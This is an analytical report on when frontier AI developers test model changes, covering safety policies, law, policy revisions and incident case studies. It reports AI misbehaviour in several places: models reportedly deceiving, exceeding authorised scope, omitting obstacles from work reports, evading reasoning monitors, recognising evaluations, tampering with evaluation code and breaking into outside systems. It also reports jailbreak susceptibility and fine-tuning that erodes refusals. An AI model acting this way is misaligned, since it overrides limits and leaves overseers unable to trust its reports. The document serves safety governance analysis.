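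Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, although the company can exempt low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google DeepMind also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

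Google DeepMind checks for an increase when a round of post-training ends, by looking at various checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights. It considers the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and it may run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. This timing is more definite than OpenAI's "from time to time", but editing a prompt or replacing a filter would not trigger the check, because neither is post-training.

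The company compares each new version with the last version that had a full assessment, so small gains add up until they require another assessment. If a rise of 10 points required a full assessment and each update added 3, the fourth update would trigger it.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly sets deadlines for publishing analysis. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The reports must include evaluation results, but these deadlines don't determine when the tests must run.

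Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with each report or to track and disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changed a safeguard the day after that cut-off and took the full six months to publish its next report, the change could be in effect for about seven months before the public read about it. Anthropic might well test the change the same day, but outsiders could not confirm this in the meantime.

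### How long a test result stays valid

The argument for waiting between evaluations depends on a safety margin. If a model is well below a dangerous level and can approach it only so fast, the developer has time before it needs to look again. The longest safe interval is the distance to the threshold divided by the fastest plausible growth:

$$T_{\max} = \frac{D}{g_{\max}}$$

On a hypothetical test, a score of 80 would indicate a dangerous capability. A model that scores 65 is 15 points away. If the developer is confident that scores can't rise by more than 30 points a year, it can wait 15/30 of a year, or six months. If it needs six weeks to run the next evaluation and prepare safeguards, it has to start within about four and a half months.

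Both numbers are hard to know. Suppose the testers used weak elicitation and the model could have scored 70. The distance is then 10 points, and the safe interval falls to four months. If growth could also reach 45 points a year, the interval falls to under three months, less than half of what the developer first calculated. The developer has to use the fastest plausible growth rate, because an interval based on the average would be too long whenever progress was faster than average.

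A developer can do the same calculation in compute. Anthropic's original policy combined its fourfold trigger with a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed would need at least a sixfold rise in effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The next test would come after a fourfold rise, when the model would still be at least a 1.5-fold rise from that level.

In its 2024 review, however, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

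Google DeepMind builds the margin into what it calls an alert threshold, a warning level below the critical one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that the company's published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

The reviewers were examining a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The argument relied on tests of the model's stealth and situational awareness (its understanding of its own circumstances).

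The reviewers objected that situational awareness, and some of the abilities that underlie stealth, also make a product more useful. The company would therefore be working to improve the abilities whose absence made the model safe. This affects the growth figure in the formula, because an ability that engineers are trying to improve may rise faster than its past record suggests. The reviewers also wanted Google DeepMind to say what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

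They also found it unclear whether "AI model" in the argument meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. Until a developer settles this, it can't say which changes should invalidate the argument. If the argument covers only the weights, it still formally holds after the developer adds a memory feature, even if that feature gives the model much better knowledge of its circumstances.

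Google DeepMind allows for some of this. Under its 2026 framework, it may test more often or adjust an alert threshold if progress suggests that the buffer has become inadequate. It may also update the threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model's abilities are still far from critical. That can be sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it means that the threshold, like the testing interval, depends on the developer's judgement of how far the model is from critical abilities.

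### Changes that happen all at once

Testing only after large changes works when danger grows gradually. A model usually gets better at planning experiments or finding software flaws over months of training, so fully evaluating these skills after every prompt edit would waste experts' time.

A safeguard can fail in a single step. If an engineer accidentally disconnects the classifier that screens questions about pathogens, the system loses that protection as soon as the new configuration loads, even if the developer tested the classifier thoroughly the day before. A model's tendencies can shift just as suddenly, as Grok's did after the unapproved prompt edits at xAI.

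When a single change can bring a model to the threshold, the formula has no maximum growth rate to use, and no testing interval is short enough. The developer has to test each such change before release. The reasoning that supports waiting six months to reassess a model's knowledge of virology therefore also supports testing its safeguards on every change that could affect them.

Capabilities can jump too, though less often, as when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a payment wallet. Outsiders may also find better ways to use a model after release, even if the developer changes nothing. OpenAI therefore treats any single attempt to measure capability as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. This is a reason to keep a generous margin and to watch for improvements made by outsiders, which testing the developer's own changes would not reveal.

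Supporters of trigger points can answer much of this by running light tests between the full ones. Google DeepMind's checks after post-training are a partial example. The result is much like the layered scheme of Badagi and colleagues. The remaining disagreement is about when the light tests should run. A server that runs them by default on prompts and safeguards would catch the disconnected classifier, but a policy that allows them when someone thinks a model's risk has changed would miss it, because nobody expected the edit to affect the classifier.

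OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that monitoring after deployment may address some risks better than testing before release, including harmful manipulation such as political influence campaigns. That is plausible for a campaign that shows up only across thousands of conversations. But if an edit has switched off a safeguard, monitoring finds the fault only after people have started using the model.

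### Testing a checkpoint instead of the final model

Trigger rules also don't specify which version of a model the developer evaluates. Training continues while experts run their tests, so their report may cover a checkpoint that the developer has already improved. Google DeepMind assesses various checkpoints and versions, before and after deployment, and early tests give a developer more time to prepare. A dispute arises when the developer relies on those results to release a later version.

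The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tested checkpoints and then continued developing them. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

According to the same report, the time for testing fell sharply, from six months for GPT-4 to only days for o3, a later reasoning model. OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, which require custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automation.

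OpenAI's reply is fairly convincing for capabilities, since a model doesn't normally acquire expert knowledge of chemistry in the last few days of post-training. The reply is less convincing for tendencies and refusals, which late post-training is often meant to change. "Nearly identical" might also mean that the weights are close, that the benchmark scores are close, or that the model behaves the same way in the rare cases that matter for safety. Evidence for one of these wouldn't establish the others.

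The company could support its claim at modest cost by running the same automated tests on the checkpoint and the final model and publishing the differences. If the results matched, the expert findings on the checkpoint would probably apply to the final model. If refusals differed greatly, the company would need to repeat the safeguard tests, even if it had no reason to repeat a laboratory study.

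### What the law counts as a significant change

Lawmakers face the same difficulty, since a rule that covers every edit would produce an enormous number of reports, while one limited to new models would miss important updates. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all avoid a fixed numerical test for changes, but they differ in how much discretion they give the developer.

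Companies can voluntarily follow the European code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's main test, a developer must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The code's examples go beyond training and include a material change in the model's tendencies, access to additional tools, more computation at the time of use, and new integrations. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment and update its report before releasing the change.

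Signatories also commit to running lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or similar conditions. The code says they "will" do so, which is firmer than the "may" in OpenAI's own document. The code also excuses a developer from the six-month report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and access it has) have not changed, whereas OpenAI's version of that exception considers only material changes to capabilities.

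California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, for the models it covers, but it sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. Large developers must instead describe in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

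To decide whether a model has been substantially modified, Google DeepMind uses its two-part test of whether a change increases capability and undermines the justification. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its California document, but the framework's criteria for updating a report apply to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI does not separately define a substantially modified model. The California rule therefore gives outsiders little to check unless the developer writes a clear test, which the rule then makes public.

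The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Later amendments brought the Act, which takes effect in January 2027, much closer to California's law. Like that law, the amended Act appears to let developers largely decide what counts as a substantial modification.

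The difference between the European and American approaches is clearest when a change is outside the weights. Suppose a developer relaxes the classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests, because it has been blocking too many requests from students. Under the European code, the developer would have to reassess the model's risks before release if the classifier was part of the reason for accepting them. In California, the developer could argue that it has not modified the frontier model because the classifier is separate software. It would still have to comply with whatever its published framework says about safeguards, but it might not have to publish a new report.

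## The case that authority over releases matters more than automation

All of these rules let the developer set its own thresholds and judge its own results. People who think authority over releases matters more than automation consider this a bigger weakness than infrequent testing.

For example, the automatic check described earlier blocked a prompt edit because acceptable answers to users in distress fell by 2.3 percentage points, and the developer allowed a fall of only one. Suppose the head of the product wants the edit released this week. She could override the block, which would put her name in the log. But if she controls the check's settings, she could instead raise the permitted fall to 2.5 points or delete the crisis requests from the stored set, and the same edit would pass. After either change, the log would show an ordinary successful release.

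An automatic check constrains only the people who can't alter it. To make it constrain the product team, a company needs something like McGregor and Hostetler's separate verification team to control the thresholds, the stored requests and the overrides. The company also has to control edits to the check as strictly as edits to the product.

Authority affects every term in the formula r × d × a. It affects a, the chance that a detected fault blocks the release, and whoever controls the check can also lower r by dropping a test or lower d by loosening a threshold. Running more tests gives nobody comparable power over who decides, which is a good reason to settle authority first.

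How independent such a team must be is less clear. A safety team inside the company can refuse a product manager, but both usually answer to the same chief executive, who can overrule the team or change the policy. On the strictest version of this view, only someone outside the company can hold it to its promise.

### What test results leave out

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and presents three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. In the third, the reviewers argue that tests of a model alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm, and that the developer also needs evidence about its procedures and organisation. They describe four gaps and consider any one of them enough to undermine confidence in a deployment.

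One gap is change control. The reviewers argue that safety evidence for version X guarantees nothing about version X+δ, the same model after a small change, unless the developer has controlled the change and run regression tests. They cite the CrowdStrike outage as an example. They are right that there is no guarantee, but results for X are usually some evidence about X+δ. The strength of that evidence depends on what changed, which a developer without change control may not know.

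The testing software may also contain errors, or the model may interfere with it. A model that a company uses internally to write code might be able to access the evaluation software. OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra describes a similar threat. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model could alter evaluation code or results, and that such contributions "may look like ordinary work". An automatic check that runs corrupted software would repeat the wrong result on every model change.

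The reviewers also want evidence about governance. A good test score doesn't show that a company will maintain its oversight when commercial pressure grows. Google DeepMind conceded in its own safety case that economic incentives might lead a developer to oversee its AI less strictly than the argument assumed. The reviewers found no organisational commitment in response, and they call for defined routes for raising concerns and someone with a veto.

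The last gap is culture and competence. Safety-critical industries require people in safety roles to demonstrate their competence, and the reviewers say that AI evaluation has no comparable framework. They note that Google DeepMind itself called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". In their view, a process for assuring competence would probably have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

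The counter-case only partly supports the authority view, because it lists change control and regression testing alongside veto power without ranking them. Its evidence is also indirect, because the reviewers don't show that AI developers with stronger governance release safer models. They rely on established practice in aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices, where they say nobody treats product testing as sufficient. Elsewhere in the review, they explain that such industries often have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can do by testing a system only from the outside.

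They also had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. The company may have vetoes and change records that it had no reason to describe in a research paper.

### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. On 3 October 2026, having resigned that week, he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*. In passages that thezvi reproduces, he says the companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to go "deeper than specific rules or new laws".

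Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds problems and strengthens the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argues that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that they grow as models become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him saying that the approach starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

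He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and enough redundancy that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never knowingly met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wants new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and changing who approves releases would not provide that.

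Robinson helped write OpenAI's rules and had an unusually close view of how they worked, so his doubts about relying on rules deserve some weight. Voice of Sikkim also reports his view that stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the companies, which fits the strict version of the authority argument. However, he complains mainly about haste and missing expertise, not about executives overruling failed tests, and haste could weaken the tests as easily as the response to them.

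OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was more receptive, calling the core of the criticism, that professional safety engineering hasn't taken enough root in AI, "substantial and correct".

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to popularise iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from real use when they can't learn otherwise, but he objects to releasing a system with known flaws when the release teaches the developer nothing new. In such a case the developer has already found the flaws, and more testing would help only if it changed somebody's decision.

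### How developers revise their own promises

A company's leaders can also loosen the policy that its tests enforce. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers do this and whether they tell their readers.

The study collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety policies and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. xAI made four of the revisions, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made two each, and Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver made one each.

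Zhu matched each commitment with its counterpart in the next version. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who carried it out, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would publish, or what followed from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, for example, but renumbering a section wasn't. A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weakened.

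For each material change, Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Excluding commitments that moved in both directions, the share is 70%. xAI, which made 43 of these 230 changes, published no account of its revisions. The other six companies described their changes as follows.

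| What the company's account told readers | Weakened commitments (187) | Strengthened commitments (54) |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Only the commitment or its general class | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Nothing that identified the change | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |

Companies fully announced a smaller share of weakenings than of strengthenings, but left about the same share of each unannounced. The difference comes from partial announcements, which were more common for weakenings and were the hardest to code consistently.

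Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed many of the codes individually, including all 249 on which repeated runs by the model disagreed with the existing codes. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they usually agreed with the study on whether an account mentioned a change. Their agreement on whether it announced the change fully or partially was too low, by the usual standard, to support even tentative conclusions. No second human coded the changes independently. The study is therefore better evidence that companies often fail to announce weakenings clearly than that they announce improvements more clearly.

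Some of these changes affected the testing rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework introduced the allowance for fine-tuned, distilled and quantized versions of models below its "High" threshold, but its twelve-item changelog did not mention this. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. Meta was more open, stating in its changelog that the consequence of a "high" risk result had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

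Companies sometimes changed a policy without giving it a new version number. Meta, for example, narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that matched existing frontier capabilities, only those that exceeded them.

xAI's change in June 2026 would have been particularly awkward for an automatic check. Its policy had set a limit on dishonesty of less than one in two on a test called MASK. The new version replaced that figure with a general criterion for acceptable risk. A server could have blocked a model that scored 60% under the old policy, but the new one gives it no number to compare with the score.

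#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic announced the best-known weakening of its safety policy. Under the previous policy, it would monitor each model's capabilities during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the model became at least as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes delay depend on whether the company is ahead of its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay development and deployment as needed to meet that standard, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

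Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment" and preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached higher levels of risk. It would continue to describe the risks it thinks the whole industry must address together. The reasoning seems to be that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors continue, and that replacing an unrealistic promise is better than breaking it later. That argument is reasonable, but it means the promise applies least when competition, and so the temptation to cut corners, is strongest.

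Anthropic had loosened the pledge before. In its original policy, the company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account of that revision. The account of the 2026 revision was much longer, at about 14,000 words, but fully identified only 28 of the 86 material changes.

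Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthened or weakened it. California and the European Union already require some explanation of a revision, but a general description can meet that requirement. A full list would help outsiders notice when a company lowers a threshold, but it would not prevent the company from doing so.

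The study supports the claim that a developer can't bind itself very tightly with a document it controls. It doesn't show that any weakened commitment led to a dangerous release. Some revisions may have corrected bad rules, and the count gives a minor reporting promise the same weight as a pledge to pause. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and a company can do more than its policy requires.

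### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI apparently did so on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users about the work it had done. Voice of Sikkim adds that Jain reportedly said the model had shown higher levels of deception.

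Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Suppose a model has to update a website but lacks the password. A lazy model gives up too soon, while an overly persistent one might search a colleague's files for it. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so by withholding it OpenAI also gave up an improvement customers would have liked.

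This counts against the strict version of the authority view, because no outside body is known to have forced the decision and OpenAI acted on its own tests. Staying within scope also isn't a capability that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so OpenAI seems to have held the model to a standard beyond its published thresholds.

OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, though, and a company under less might have weighed the same results differently. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites, and President Trump was due to meet AI executives the next day. OpenAI did not stop the whole model family, and released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

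In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had also found that the model was less resistant than before to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk it past its restrictions. The company responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses, which Mowshowitz considers a partial fix.

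OpenAI gave poor communication about completed work as a reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, then released a successor that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar respect. The November comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld model, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI lowered its bar.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra left out known obstacles in 2% of its reports and OpenAI's limit was 4%. If GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 6% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 3%, OpenAI applied the same limit both times and rightly reported a regression. But if GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 7% and OpenAI had raised its limit to 8%, OpenAI's public statements could have been the same. OpenAI may also have accepted a weaker result because it had strengthened other protections. The system card says it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightened access to less restricted versions of the model.

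Outsiders can reasonably infer that OpenAI tested both models, found faults in both, and was willing to withhold one. They can't tell what score either model needed, who set the limit, or whether the safety team could have stopped the November release if others had wanted to go ahead. Jain called the bar "extremely high", but outsiders can't check this.

The tests may also have become less informative between the two models OpenAI released. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, the same score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. OpenAI could answer many of these questions by publishing both models' scores on the same tests, along with the limits it applied and when it set them.

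### What an authority needs in order to act

OpenAI's leaders could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for these reasons because the company had tested that model. If they had seen only the results for GPT-6 Astra, they would have had the same authority but much less reason to stop the release. The best reply to the authority view is that a veto is of little use without test results for the actual change.

The cases described earlier support this reply. A safety board with an absolute veto couldn't have stopped the first unapproved edit to Grok's prompt, because nobody would have told the board about it. A failed flattery test might not have changed OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI would have found it harder to dismiss than some testers' unease.

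The need for automation also depends on how often the product changes. A committee that met weekly would have to delay most versions of a product like Claude Code or approve them almost unread. To control changes at that pace, whoever has authority needs to set a rule in advance, such as a maximum fall in acceptable answers, and let a server apply it. Automation matters less for a new flagship model, because people have time to read the results and argue about them.

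A developer should therefore start with whichever is weaker, its test coverage or its response to the faults it finds. Suppose two developers have tests that catch half of the harmful changes they examine. One tests 10% of its harmful changes and acts on 90% of the faults it finds, while the other tests 90% and acts on 10%. Each stops 4.5% of harmful changes, but the first would gain most from running its tests automatically, and the second from giving someone the power to refuse a release.

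Neither improvement would last if the product team could still edit the check. Product engineers can run the server as long as someone outside the team controls the thresholds, the stored requests and the log. The head of the product could still ask for a permitted fall of 2.5 points, but that person could read the 70 unacceptable answers first and could refuse.

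## How often small changes alter a model's behaviour

The value of testing every change depends on how often small changes make a model less safe, and on whether developers can identify those changes beforehand. If small changes almost never do harm, testing them all will mostly delay harmless releases. If they do harm fairly often, in ways engineers can't predict, testing only after large changes will miss many regressions. This is the main disagreement between supporters of the two approaches, and neither side has good figures.

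The most detailed evidence comes from developers' explanations of what went wrong. In most of these cases, we can tell which term of the r × d × a formula failed: whether the relevant test ran (r), whether it detected the fault (d), or whether the developer acted on what it found (a).

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

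In its longer account, OpenAI blames a combination of changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A server that tested each change separately could therefore have passed all of them.

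OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results looked good. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not included that work in its deployment tests. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the update with everyone else's, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive test results despite the testers' unease, a decision Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake in the episode.

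The automated suite ran, but it had almost no chance of detecting this fault because nothing in it measured sycophancy, so running it ten times as often would not have helped. Testers partly detected the fault, but their concerns were not acted on.

OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and so didn't proactively announce it. A trigger point based on the company's own estimate of the update's size might well have exempted it from further tests.

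Once the problem was clear, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The emergency edit was also a model change, so a rule requiring a slow test before every change would have left users with the faulty version for longer. Any such rule needs a fast route for repairs.

### Claude's serving software, August and September 2025

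Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that run Claude. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected more than others because a user's later requests tended to go to the same server.

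Two more faults appeared in late August. A bad setting on one type of chip occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Engineers also rewrote the code that chooses each next word, and removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the problem that made it necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which could now make the model discard its most probable next word. Knight Capital's engineers made a similar mistake in 2005.

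Anthropic normally checks changes like these with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a release to a small group first. The evaluations didn't show the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a test of 1,000 requests sends about eight there, and Claude may still answer most of them well. The word-choice bug was even harder to catch, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and it came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

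The main failure was therefore in d. For the traffic change, r probably also failed, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't reveal that the router is sending users elsewhere. Anthropic responded by promising to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. That check is easy to run and precise, but it would not detect either of the other two faults.

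### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Three changes made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, each in a different way. The last was the 100-word limit on its answers.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks but much less delay, and Anthropic decided the loss was acceptable. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. A blocking evaluation would have required someone to sign off on the decision, but Anthropic had already made it deliberately.

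On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude gradually lost access to the reasons for what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it.

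The prompt edit of 16 April limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and also limited the length of final answers. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regressions. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had not run that evaluation on the edit in its earlier testing. If it already had the evaluation in April, the failure was in not running it, and of these cases, this one best supports running every evaluation on every change.

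Anthropic seems to have drawn the same conclusion. It promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less intelligent. No other developer discussed here responded to an incident with a rule so close to testing every change. But the rule covers only one product's prompt, and Anthropic presented it as a way to protect quality. The company didn't say that a failed evaluation would block an edit or that the suite would include safety tests.

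Both of Anthropic's accounts concern quality, and neither reports that Claude became more willing to help with anything dangerous. But they show that changes to routing, default settings or a single line of a prompt can alter what users get while the weights stay the same, and that a company with many tests can take weeks to find out. Complaints from programmers about bad code helped Anthropic isolate the problems. A safety fault could enter by the same routes and might last longer, because someone who asks for dangerous help and gets it has no reason to complain.

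### Grok, May and July 2025

In May 2025, an unapproved prompt edit at xAI led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone had bypassed the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every edit. It also promised stricter checks on employees' changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

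Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code that feeds instructions to the chatbot, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions. By experimenting with them, the company identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. With these lines in place, Grok tended to echo extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

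This may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had edited Grok's public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The company's statement doesn't mention this edit. The two changes came days apart, so outsiders can't say how much each contributed.

By xAI's account, review apparently failed again. The full statement, reproduced on the web page *groks instructies*, says that the company tests changes to Grok before releasing them. But the tests it describes start when xAI has a new version of the underlying model to connect, and in this case the model hadn't changed. After the repair, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies, to confirm that they no longer did. A similar simulation before release would probably have caught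 the fault, because the replies were so blatant. The public review of prompts that xAI had introduced in May could not have caught it, because the old instructions came from code.

A related fault then appeared without any new edit. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". A test that runs only when the developer changes something would not have found this, because the change was in the search results. This is a good reason to run some tests on a schedule as well, as Badagi and colleagues recommend. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations at trigger points, but neither would help much with a fault that does its damage in 16 hours.

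### Fine-tuning

These incidents became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how risky small changes usually are. In an experiment, researchers choose the change first, then measure the model before and after making it.

The longest line of research on small changes concerns fine-tuning on harmless data. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that this could weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites that paper and several later ones for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can do severe damage.

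Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how consistently fine-tuning lowers a model's safety. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, each with 14,624 examples. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data. These runs and some further experiments produced 150 checkpoints. They sent each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and counted how many it fulfilled.

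Harmful answers increased substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied even when only the random seed changed. In the most extreme example, two versions of the Llama model with the same data and settings fulfilled 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. A developer that tested one version and released the other would have misjudged the released model's rate by nine percentage points.

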